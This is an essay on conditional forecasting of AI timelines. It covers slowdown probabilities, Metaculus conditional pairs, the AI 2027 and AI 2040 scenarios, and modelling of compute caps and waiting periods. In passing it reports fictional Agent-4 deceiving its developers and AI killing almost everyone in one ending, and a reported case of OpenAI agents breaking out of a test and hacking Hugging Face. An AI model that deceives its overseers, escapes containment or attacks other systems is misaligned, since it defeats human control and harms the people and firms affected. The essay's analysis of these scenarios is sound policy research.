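P is the unconditional probability that the milestone arrives by a given date. N is the probability without a slowdown, S is the probability with one, and q is the chance of a slowdown.

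Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore appear to disagree if one published the 60% that assumes no slowdown and the other published the unconditional 50%.

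The 25% has to come from a separate estimate of how governments and companies behave. In this example, raising the chance of a slowdown by ten percentage points lowers the answer by four points. A forecaster who can only narrow that chance to between 10% and 50% gets an answer between 40% and 56%.

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts that assume no slowdown, N, but no matching figure for a slowdown. A reader can still set limits on the unconditional probability. If N is 60% and the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the unconditional probability is between 45%, if a slowdown would make the milestone impossible by that date, and 60%, if a slowdown would make no difference.

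This calculation works for probabilities but not for median dates. If the median is 2029 without a slowdown and 2045 with one, weighting those years by 75% and 25% gives 2033. But the probability by the end of 2030 is 50%, as calculated above, so the unconditional median is 2030. The forecaster has to weight the probabilities for each year and find the year in which the total reaches 50%.

The cases must also cover every possibility without overlapping. A government might speed AI up with a crash programme, which needs its own case. If a crash programme has a 10% chance and raises the probability of the milestone to 75%, and the chance of a slowdown stays at 25%, the overall probability of the milestone becomes 51.5%.

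### Baselines that assume current law

Government agencies have published conditional forecasts for decades. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress, produces a baseline that generally assumes current tax and spending laws stay in force. If a tax cut expires in three years under current law, the baseline usually includes the expiry, even if everyone expects Congress to extend it. Members of Congress can then compare a bill with the baseline to see how much it would raise or lower the deficit.

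The policy a forecast assumes can greatly change its result. In August 2012, large tax cuts were about to expire and automatic spending cuts were about to begin. The CBO's baseline assumed both would happen and projected that federal debt would fall to about 58% of GDP by 2022. The CBO also published an alternative in which Congress extended most of the tax cuts and cancelled the automatic spending cuts, and debt rose to about 90%.

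People still read the baseline as a prediction. In January 2001 it showed surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, and supporters of a tax cut treated this as money the government was going to have. The government instead ran deficits of about $6 trillion over those years. The baseline assumed that laws would not change, but new laws, including the tax cut it had helped to justify, caused more than half of the difference.

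The US Energy Information Administration has had similar trouble with the reference case in its *Annual Energy Outlook*, which generally assumes that current laws and regulations don't change. Congress repeatedly extended a tax credit for wind power that was about to expire, so reference cases that assumed it would expire underestimated new wind power. Critics counted these as failed predictions, although the agency says that its projections are not predictions. The criticism was fairer for solar power, because the agency was slow to recognise how quickly costs were falling. A fair test would rerun the old model with the laws that Congress later passed, and count only the remaining error against the modellers.

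AI forecasters can expect readers to drop their conditions too. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which AI development slows down and another in which the race continues. Seven months later, they had to add a note explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Readers can miss a condition in a subordinate clause at least as easily as the difference between a most likely year and a median. Putting both numbers in the headline, one with a slowdown and one without, would make the condition harder to miss.

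A current-law baseline would also differ from the AI Futures Project's condition. It would keep existing restrictions, such as American export controls on chips, whereas development "as fast as is technically feasible" would, read literally, exclude them. The fastest feasible path is therefore an extreme case, and real obstacles can only make the date later. Current law is easier to define than that path, but it covers little of what matters in AI. No statute fixes how much a company will spend on its next training run, and a company's promise to halt training if tests reveal a danger isn't law.

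### Why a conditional probability is not the effect of a policy

Treating the difference between forecasts with and without a slowdown as the effect of the slowdown confuses an observed low input with an imposed one. The same mistake can distort estimates of a spending cap's effect. With policy the error can be large, because governments are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fast.

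In this example, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a government-imposed slowdown, a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by a given date in a fast world and a 20% chance in a slow one. A slowdown halves the chance in both cases. Alarmed governments impose one in 60% of fast worlds but only 10% of slow worlds. The table shows the outcomes in 1,000 such worlds.

| World | Number of worlds | Milestone arrives in | Chance of the milestone |
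|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a slowdown | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Fast, without a slowdown | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Slow, with a slowdown | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Slow, without a slowdown | 450 | 90 | 20% |

The milestone arrives in 125 of the 350 worlds with a slowdown, or 36%, and in 250 of the 650 worlds without one, or 38%. Forecasters who answered both conditional questions perfectly would give these two figures. A minister who subtracted one from the other would conclude that slowing AI down has almost no effect.

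But if governments imposed a slowdown in all 1,000 worlds, the milestone would arrive in 25% of them, compared with 50% if they never imposed one. The conditional figures do not show this effect because 86% of the worlds with a slowdown are fast, compared with 31% of the others. If governments acted in 90% of fast worlds instead of 60%, the conditional figures would be 37% with a slowdown and 26% without, and the policy would seem to speed AI up.

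The same problem affects the weighting calculation. Its inputs must be the probabilities a forecaster would give after learning whether a slowdown had happened. Weighting 36% and 38% by how often slowdowns occur gives 37.5%, which is correct, since the milestone arrives in 375 of the 1,000 worlds. A timeline model run with no slowdown gives 50% instead, because it treats fast and slow worlds as equally likely. Weighting 50% and 25% the same way gives 41%, which is too high.

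The AI Futures Project's dates come largely from a model that doesn't simulate governments reacting to progress, so they are more like the conditional forecast of 50% than the unconditional 38%. Getting an unconditional forecast from such a model should involve doing the weighting separately for fast and slow worlds. In the example, the chance is 56% in fast worlds and 19% in slow ones, and the average is again 37.5%.

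Subtracting one conditional figure from the other gives the effect of a policy if the policy is equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow, as it would be if governments decided by lottery. Governments don't decide that way, but a question writer can get closer to this condition by also fixing the speed of progress. For example, forecasters could assume that AI is speeding up research threefold in mid-2027, then give one date if a slowdown begins at that point and another if there is no slowdown. This would remove the largest difference between the two cases, though others would remain, such as how frightened the public was.

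### What conditional questions about AI have found

Metaculus has let people ask conditional questions since February 2023. A conditional pair joins a "parent" question, about whether the condition happens, to a "child" question about the outcome. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% if it didn't. A pair can show that two people disagree about how the events are connected even when they agree on how likely each one is.

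Two of the pairs ask how restraint would go with the date of advanced AI, and another links two events in relations between the United States and China:

| Condition | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Forecasters | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading AI companies commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | AGI on 16 May 2030 | AGI on 15 April 2028 | 15 | No |
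| The United States restricts compute before 2026 | AI that can develop AI software on 13 July 2028 | 10 April 2027 | 12 | No |
| The United States bans TikTok or forces its sale | 1% chance of a US–China AI treaty | 5% chance | 11 | Yes |

On the first pair, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI 25 months later if the companies made the commitment. On the second, they expected the AI 15 months later if the government restricted compute. These gaps are about as large as the delays from halving compute growth in the worked example on time horizons, but they come from so few people that one or two new forecasters could change them. By comparison, about 1,700 people have forecast the date of "weakly general" AI on Metaculus.

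The gaps could also underestimate or overestimate a policy's effect. If governments restrict compute mainly when AI is advancing fast, the true delay is longer than 15 months. But companies might find it easiest to promise restraint when progress has already stalled and they would give up little, in which case the true delay is shorter than 25 months.

The first condition was also weaker than its short title suggests. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) only required the companies to issue a joint statement committing themselves to constrain their AI's capabilities, so they could have met the condition without changing what they did.

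The problem with cause and effect is clearest in the TikTok pair. Metaculus forecasters thought a treaty was five times as likely without a ban or forced sale as with one, but hardly anyone would propose leaving TikTok alone to get an AI treaty. Hostility between the United States and China makes a ban more likely and a treaty less likely. When Metaculus introduced the pairs, it noted that one factor might drive both events, although it also hoped the pairs would help people measure the impact of policy decisions.

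Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true and annuls the other. Neither form of restraint in the table happened before 2026, so the forecasts of May 2030 and July 2028 will never be scored. The rule is fair, because nobody can know what would have happened, but it gives forecasters little reason to work hard on an unlikely condition. At one point forecasters put the chance of the companies' joint statement at 0.5%. A policymaker most wants to know the date after a commitment, but at those odds, careful work on that date would affect a forecaster's score on about one in 200 such questions.

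Even when a condition comes true, the platform can test only one of the two forecasts in a pair. The United States did pass a law to ban TikTok or force its sale, so Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast and scored the 1% forecast when the treaty question resolved as "no". Scoring hundreds of pairs could show whether forecasters' conditional probabilities are accurate, but not whether the gap within any pair measures the effect of the condition.

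The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* uses conditional forecasts for a different purpose, to identify which future events would be most informative about AI risk. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

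This is a sound use of conditional probabilities because the researchers wanted to know what people would learn from an event, whatever caused it. But the results can't be used to rank policies. In the two-worlds example, news of a slowdown would lower a forecaster's estimate only from 37.5% to 36%, so a question about it would score as almost useless, even though the slowdown halves the chance of the milestone.

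This method works better with conditions that nobody chooses, such as test results. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. The median forecast was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters, conditional on evaluations showing that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups thought that superhuman scores on day-long research tasks would give them little new information, since many already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

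## Writing scenario branches that turn on decisions

A scenario branch is one of several storylines that share a past and split at a named decision, so later differences should follow from that decision. This lets a scenario writer avoid a problem with conditional questions, which compare worlds that differ in more than the policy. Readers still have to trust the writer's judgement about the decision's effects.

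### Building a branch

A branch represents a choice only if the writer does four things:

1. Name the decision, the person or body that takes it, and the date. "Regulation tightens" names nobody. "In March 2028 Congress caps the cost of any one training run" names a decider and a date.
2. Keep everything before the decision the same in every branch, including how capable AI is and how far the leading company is ahead.
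3. Follow the decision through to compute, investment and research.
4. State how likely the branch is, or state that it comes without a probability.

The second step is harder than it looks, because people react to decisions before they are made. If Congress debates the cap throughout 2027, investors may have cut their spending by the time it votes. The branches should then split when the bill becomes credible, not when Congress votes. Chance events should also be the same in both branches. If a safety technique works in one branch and fails in the other for unrelated reasons, the decision doesn't explain all of the difference between them.

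Many AI scenarios divide the future by something other than a choice. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, sorts five scenarios by whether automated research makes AI progress fast and whether one developer dominates. To build them, CFG cut 25 factors to nine, each of which either happens or doesn't. That gives 512 combinations, and CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers. One of the nine factors is a binding agreement that restricts the most dangerous AI development. But CFG set aside economic crisis, chip supply and public backlash because it saw them as causes of the other factors. This kept the list short but dropped the inputs that a timeline forecaster most needs to vary.

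### *AI 2027* and the committee's vote

Kokotajlo and colleagues' April 2025 scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and the company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving the company. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The story branches in October, when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

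| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| OpenBrain's newest AI in November | Agent-5, far better at AI research than any person | Safer-1, which speeds up research 20x, compared with Agent-4's 70x |
| OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute | 20%, with no transfer from rivals | 50%, after a transfer from rivals |
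| OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent | Three months in November | None by December |
| Eventual outcome | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People keep control, but very few of them hold it |

If two committee members changed sides, one ending would become the other. The branch specifies the decision, who makes it and in which month, and the leak gives the vote a believable cause.

In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5, so a timeline model that represented the slowdown as slower compute growth would get the direction wrong. Research slows because OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 for a weaker model whose reasoning people can read.

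The chip transfer is also a separate decision. Officials draft the plan in August, before the story divides, so the president could use it after either vote. Since he uses it in only one ending, the difference between the endings combines the effects of the vote and the transfer. Separating those effects would take four branches, one for each combination of vote and transfer decision.

The slowdown sets OpenBrain back only about three months. In January 2028 the company has a new model, Safer-2, that roughly matches Agent-4 as it was the previous October.

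For a timeline forecaster, the bigger limitation of *AI 2027* is that its two storylines split so late. They share one story from mid-2025 to October 2027, and the superhuman AI researcher arrives during that period, so its arrival date is the same in both endings. No vote affects that date, although humanity's survival depends on one. *AI 2027* therefore answers critics who think its writers consider the outcome fixed, but not those who object that its arrival date is fixed.

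The part shared by both endings contains many decisions that could have had their own branches, but each goes only one way. Companies double their yearly spending on data centres to $400 billion. China's leader commits to a national AI effort in mid-2026, and the effort soon commands almost half of the country's AI compute. OpenBrain's managers keep using Agent-4 after the safety team asks them to stop. Having two endings can make a scenario look open even when it includes no alternative to the early trend.

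One remedy is to rewrite the part that the branches share. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain, whereas *AI 2027* put other companies three to nine months behind. To test the date itself, a writer would need an earlier branch, such as one in which investors refuse to fund OpenBrain's next data centres in 2026.

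Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and later added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome. They recommend neither, and they don't give odds on the vote in the story.

### *AI 2040* and the agreement with China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a scenario that branches before the most advanced AI exists. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at everything while being faster and cheaper. Under this agreement, which the project calls Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

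In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, explains the measures behind the delay. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides inspect. They cap AI capabilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

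The project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a government hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. That is one reason the plan doesn't simply stop AI for fifty years. Another is that arms-control agreements tend to collapse.

Kokotajlo described the inspections to Lawfare in August. In data centres that serve customers, the connections between chips would be too slow for efficient training, and the operators could keep users' conversations private. Data centres that train new models would have to publish everything they do.

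Total compute keeps growing under Plan A, perhaps to 10 or 100 times its current level within a few years. If the agreement then broke down, the race would resume with far more chips. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast. The plan therefore gives each government switches that can disable the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them.

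The delay comes from limits on training and research rather than a shortage of chips. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, someone who had worked on the scenario for months preferred heavy restrictions on chips while work on algorithms continues. A forecaster who wants to model "an agreement with China" has to choose between the two, because compute grows quickly under limits on training and research but slowly under chip restrictions.

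Plan A is one of five responses that presidential candidates debate in the story's 2028 election:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence at full speed |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up some of its lead over China |
| B | Slows down a little and holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each can verify |
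| S | Agrees with China to shut advanced AI development down |

The list isn't complete. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it leaves out, for example, an America that slows down alone and hopes China will follow.

### A recommendation with a probability

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as primarily a recommendation. Its forecasters don't expect governments to adopt it, but they predict what would happen if governments did. The 2040 date therefore depends on an assumed policy and is not the group's forecast for when superintelligence will arrive.

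Unlike *AI 2027*, the new scenario includes probabilities. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, its writers give a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said the team had since raised the probability of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of Plan D, the race, from 30% to 20%. The remaining 62% covers all other outcomes.

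With these odds, a reader can turn a branch into part of an unconditional forecast. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 without the agreement and no chance with it. The overall probability is then 76% if the agreement has a 5% chance of happening, and 64% if it has a 20% chance. The 64% would be somewhat higher if the agreement might collapse before the end of 2032. The calculation also treats Plans B, C, D and S as one case, although a shutdown would delay superintelligence at least as much as Plan A.

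Mixing advice with prediction makes the story harder to interpret. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the scenario, argued that readers can't tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. He also wanted its dates removed, because people would fix on 2040 and ignore the details. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports both objections and rejects the second because nobody can tell such a story properly without dates. Forecasters also need the dates, because without them the branch has no effect on a timeline. Printing "2030 without an agreement, 2040 with one" wherever the year appears would address much of Ngo's worry.

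### Policy without a political cause

Alexander explains that in Plan A, America "makes only good choices", while other countries follow their interests and try to cheat when cheating benefits them. The scenario therefore exempts the American government, one of the two in the negotiation, from ordinary politics.

The scenario does include some pressure. Alarming new AI systems convince officials that they have lost control, and AI dominates the 2028 election. But Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret writing almost nothing important into the period before the agreement with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home would probably come first and make the agreement easier to reach.

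A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project announcement questioned two other assumptions. One is that by 2028 politicians will see AI policy and competition with China as a single issue. The other is that the government will leave AI companies in private hands, although it has legal powers to take them over and a candidate could win votes by promising to. Another critic, Kyle Corbitt, doubted that Canadians would let China build thousands of data centres in their country. Mowshowitz answered such doubts by saying that political change tends to look hopelessly naive until the reasons for it become compelling. Events in July 2026 give him some support. Fortune (2026) reported that alarm at the Hugging Face incident spread inside the AI companies and that a public letter called for a slowdown that governments could verify.

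The same policy can delay AI by different amounts depending on why governments adopted it. An agreement signed after an AI disaster would add little delay if frightened investors had already stopped funding data centres. It would add much more if governments signed it during a boom, with record orders for chips. If a branch leaves out the cause of the policy, readers can't tell which case applies or estimate the branch's probability.

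The omission does less harm in a recommendation. The AI Futures Project wanted to know whether its plan would work if a government tried it, so it had to assume that one did. It calls its method "scenario scrutiny". The planner writes a detailed, plausible story in which a proposal succeeds, and looks for where the story stops being plausible. The exercise helps find side effects, such as the danger of a breakdown after years of adding chips, but it can't show that anyone will adopt the plan.

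### Vivid stories and likely ones

Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to happen. If ten events each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only 35%. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario included the break.

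Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had the opposite reaction to Plan A. Mowshowitz quotes him as first thinking that too many unlikely things had to go right, then deciding that this reflected the difficulty of the problem. Both can be correct. The 5–20% estimate avoids part of the trap because it covers anything similar to Plan A, including versions with no data centres in Mongolia, rather than only the exact story, which is far less likely.

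The number of branches that show an outcome doesn't indicate how likely it is. Because policymakers have more need to prepare for misuse, CFG left out futures in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale. It said explicitly that these futures were not unlikely. The warning matters because policymakers read these scenarios. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look*.

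### How climate researchers separate policy from circumstances

CFG's methods draw partly on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which climate researchers use to separate climate policy from other assumptions. The five pathways describe how population, education, economic growth and technology could develop this century if governments adopted no new climate policy. Modellers then add enough policy to a pathway to hold warming to a chosen level. The label SSP2-4.5, for example, means the second pathway with 4.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100.

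This lets researchers compare the same society with and without climate policy, or ask how hard the same target would be to reach in different societies. Some combinations don't work. In the pathway dominated by rivalry between regions, no model produced a scenario that limited warming to about 2°C.

An AI forecaster could copy this design by writing a few paths for investors' confidence, chip supply and the difficulty of finding better algorithms. The forecaster would run each path once without new policy and once with a policy such as a US–China agreement. *AI 2027* has only one such path. CFG has several, but its list of nine factors mixes technical facts, such as whether a reliable safety method exists, with political choices. Paths and policy would be harder to separate than in climate research, because AI could change the economy and politics within a few years, and fast progress makes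 governments more likely to act.

### The dispute over "business as usual"

Before the SSPs, climate researchers relied on four scenarios called Representative Concentration Pathways. RCP8.5, the one with the highest emissions, assumed no climate policy, while the other three included at least some effort to limit emissions. Four teams built them with different assumptions about population and the economy, so the gap between RCP8.5 and the others doesn't measure the effect of policy. But RCP8.5 was the only option for anyone who needed a future without climate policy, and many scientists and journalists came to call it "business as usual", a phrase its developers had used in 2011.

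In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading. RCP8.5 came from the high end of the no-policy scenarios available when researchers chose it, and reaching it would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by then, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5.

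Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario later that year. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions for 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total, and that it best matched the emissions expected up to 2050 under current and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match to 2050 depended on high emissions from land use, and that projected emissions from fossil fuels were well below those in RCP8.5. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) noted that recent changes in the energy sector had made such high emissions unlikely, though it kept a similar scenario for studying severe risks.

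Hausfather and Peters were right to object to calling RCP8.5 "business as usual", even though the scenario remained useful. The phrase can mean that governments adopt no climate policy, or that they carry on as they are. By 2020 the two meanings described different futures, because many governments had climate policies and clean energy had become much cheaper. The IPCC attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so readers judged how likely RCP8.5 was from its label.

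The close match up to 2020 was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because emission scenarios differ little in their early years. Readers could easily make the same mistake with *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz calls its predictions remarkably accurate so far, but events up to late 2026 can test only the part of the story that both endings share.

Plan D could come to be treated as the expected outcome, as the RCP8.5 emissions scenario often was in climate research. The AI Futures Project treats Plan D as the default, yet by August gave it only a 20% chance. The group's timeline forecasts assume the fastest feasible development, so they fit Plan D better than any of the other plans. Reading those forecasts as unconditional may do little harm for a milestone in 2027, because none of the five plans takes effect before 2029 in the scenario. But for a milestone in the 2030s, the date could be wrong by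 a decade.

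## Adding policy levers to a timeline model

A scenario writer can have two governments limit AI in 2029 and describe what follows. A modeller who adds the same decision to a timeline model has to specify which input changes, when, by how much and for how long. The model can then estimate how many months the decision adds to the timeline.

### Running the model twice

The procedure has four steps:

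1. Define the measure precisely enough for a company to follow it. "Slow AI down" is too vague, but "from January 2027, use at most 15% of compute for research that makes AI more capable" isn't.
2. Decide which input the measure changes and by how much, and where the freed money or chips go.
3. Run the model many times without the measure and as many times with it, using the same random draws for all the other inputs.
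4. Subtract the dates within each pair of runs, and report the median difference and its spread.

The third step is easy to get wrong, as the invented example from the first section shows. In that example, effective compute grows 12.6x a year while spending triples each year, and 4.2x a year while spending is flat. Here, a cap freezes spending after 12 months, and the modeller doesn't know the size of the gap to the milestone. Each row below is one draw.

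| Gap to the milestone | Months without the cap | Months with the cap | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 1,000x | 33 | 49 | 16 |
| 10,000x | 44 | 68 | 24 |

If the modeller drew a new gap for every run, a run without the cap could have a 10,000x gap while the matching run with the cap had a 10x gap. The cap would then seem to bring the milestone forward by 33 months. Using the same draws with and without the cap, a technique statisticians call common random numbers, prevents this. It also avoids a problem with conditional questions, where the worlds with a slowdown differ from the others in other ways too.

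The median delay is 16 months, but the spread also matters because the cap has no effect in runs where the milestone arrives before the cap starts. In some models, there are runs where the milestone never arrives, so the delay can't be calculated for those runs. The modeller can instead report how much the cap changes the probability of arrival by a fixed year.

Pairing removes the noise from random draws but not the errors in the model. The table assumes that algorithms improve as fast under the cap as without it, and an error in that assumption would affect every row.

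### Why the AI Futures Project simulated the training run

Before August 2026, the AI Futures Model couldn't represent a sudden cut in compute properly. It multiplied all the computation that had gone into training by the current efficiency of algorithms:

E(t) = A(t) × ∫ T(s) ds

E is effective compute, T is the computation spent on training per year, and A is the efficiency of algorithms. In this formula, a better algorithm immediately improves the value of every operation ever performed, including those from years ago. In reality a company has to train with the new algorithm to benefit from it. A simulated training run applies each algorithm only to the computation that the company performs with it:

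E(t) = ∫ A(s) × T(s) ds

Suppose a company has 100 units of effective compute when a law cuts the training it adds each year from 100 units to 10. Over the next year, its algorithms become three times as efficient. The old formula gives (100 + 10) × 3 = 330 units, so the company's AI would improve a great deal despite very little new training. The new formula gives about 118. A modeller could also represent the cut in the old formula by dividing all past training by ten, but that would treat the company as having lost a model it already has.

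The AI Futures Project made the change because it expected better estimates of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming experts at nearly everything, and because it wanted to predict the effect of policies that reduce compute. In the revised model, takeoff is somewhat slower even without such a policy, because companies need time to retrain. A company with a tenth of the research compute goes through takeoff about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

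### Four proposals for the United States

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed four measures that the government could impose domestically.

| Measure | Example | Input that changes |
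|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving customers | Compute for training and research falls to zero |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Compute for everything else falls to 5% at most |
| Limit on the AI used in research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | AI labour becomes less capable |
| Maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Depends on what the company does to reduce its risk |

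They would start with the pause as a stopgap and then choose either minimum shares or a limit on the AI used in research. The second measure requires companies to publish their safety research so that auditors don't have to judge what counts as safety. A company gains little from disguising work on better AI as safety research if its rivals can read the results.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best of the four if a government could carry it out well, but it is also the hardest to model. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) represents it as a ceiling on the monthly chance that people lose control of AI. A company near the ceiling slows down just enough to stay below it and moves the freed compute to safety research. The delay therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

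In Gan's example, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. With all of the company's compute, they need at least 17 months. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, they need at least 34 months.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

Rules that move compute into safety research delay AI only if the compute comes out of capability research, meaning research that makes AI more capable. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability advances at the rate:

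dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)<sup>ε</sup>

F is capability, from 0 (the automated coder) to 1 (AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks). K is the company's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share used for capability research. φ measures how much the current AI speeds up research. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so research with a quarter of the compute goes half as fast. Without policy, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and F reaches 1 after 18 months.

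If the extra safety compute comes from customers, x doesn't change and every capability arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, x falls and the dates move back. The month in which F reaches 1 satisfies:

2<sup>t/12</sup> = 1 + 1.83/√(x/x<sub>0</sub>)

Here x<sub>0</sub> is the original share. Halving the share gives 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

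Taking compute from customers doesn't change any date, but it can lower the chance of catastrophe. Gan starts from an AI Futures Project example in which that chance is 75%. It falls to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months and the company does much of the extra safety research early. The 75% is a judgement, but the example shows why a modeller who evaluates a safety policy should report risk as well as dates.

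Gan also finds that taking compute from customers isn't always less harmful than taking it from research. Slowing research hurts customers too, because they wait longer for better AI and for the chips that would be freed when research ends. If customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's compute once research ends, taking compute from them now harms them less than making them wait longer. Below that share, taking it from research harms them less.

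### A 15% cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then shift compute away from capability research. The example company in the paper uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

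Gan's formula gives a similar answer. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% makes research about half as fast, and F then reaches 1 after 27 months instead of 18. The two estimates aren't independent, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean work.

Both depend on how strongly research speed responds to compute. Under Gan's square-root relationship, a tenfold cut in compute makes research 3.2 times slower, while in the revised AI Futures Model it makes research six times slower. The second figure is higher partly because the cut in that model reduces experiments, automated researchers and training runs at once. No company has yet cut its research compute this far, so companies' records under an actual cap would help settle the question.

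The definition of capability research also affects the delay. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Under a looser definition, a company could meet the 15% cap partly by relabelling projects, so the input in the model would have to fall by less than the full drop from 64% to 15%.

A cap's start date could matter as much as its percentage. In its November 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project called it likely that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If one does arrive then, a cap starting in January 2028 would be too late to delay it.

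### Why a 60-day wait causes a 126-day delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested 60-day and 14-day waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

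A single 60-day wait would delay progress by at most 60 days. But the rule applies to every new model, so researchers always work with AI that is 60 days behind the newest. This slows their research a little at each stage, and the delays add up. The slower research also means the next model is finished later, and it is then held back for 60 days too.

A simplified calculation shows how large the total becomes. At any moment, the wait slows research by roughly the amount that AI has sped it up during the last 60 days. Adding these losses over the whole period gives:

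delay ≈ wait × ln(final research speed ÷ initial research speed)

If AI makes research 2.7 times as fast over the period, the delay equals the wait. If AI makes it ten times as fast, the delay is 2.3 times the wait. Even a hundredfold speed-up would give a delay of only 4.6 times the wait, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the speed-up. Gould and Bostock attribute the small delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

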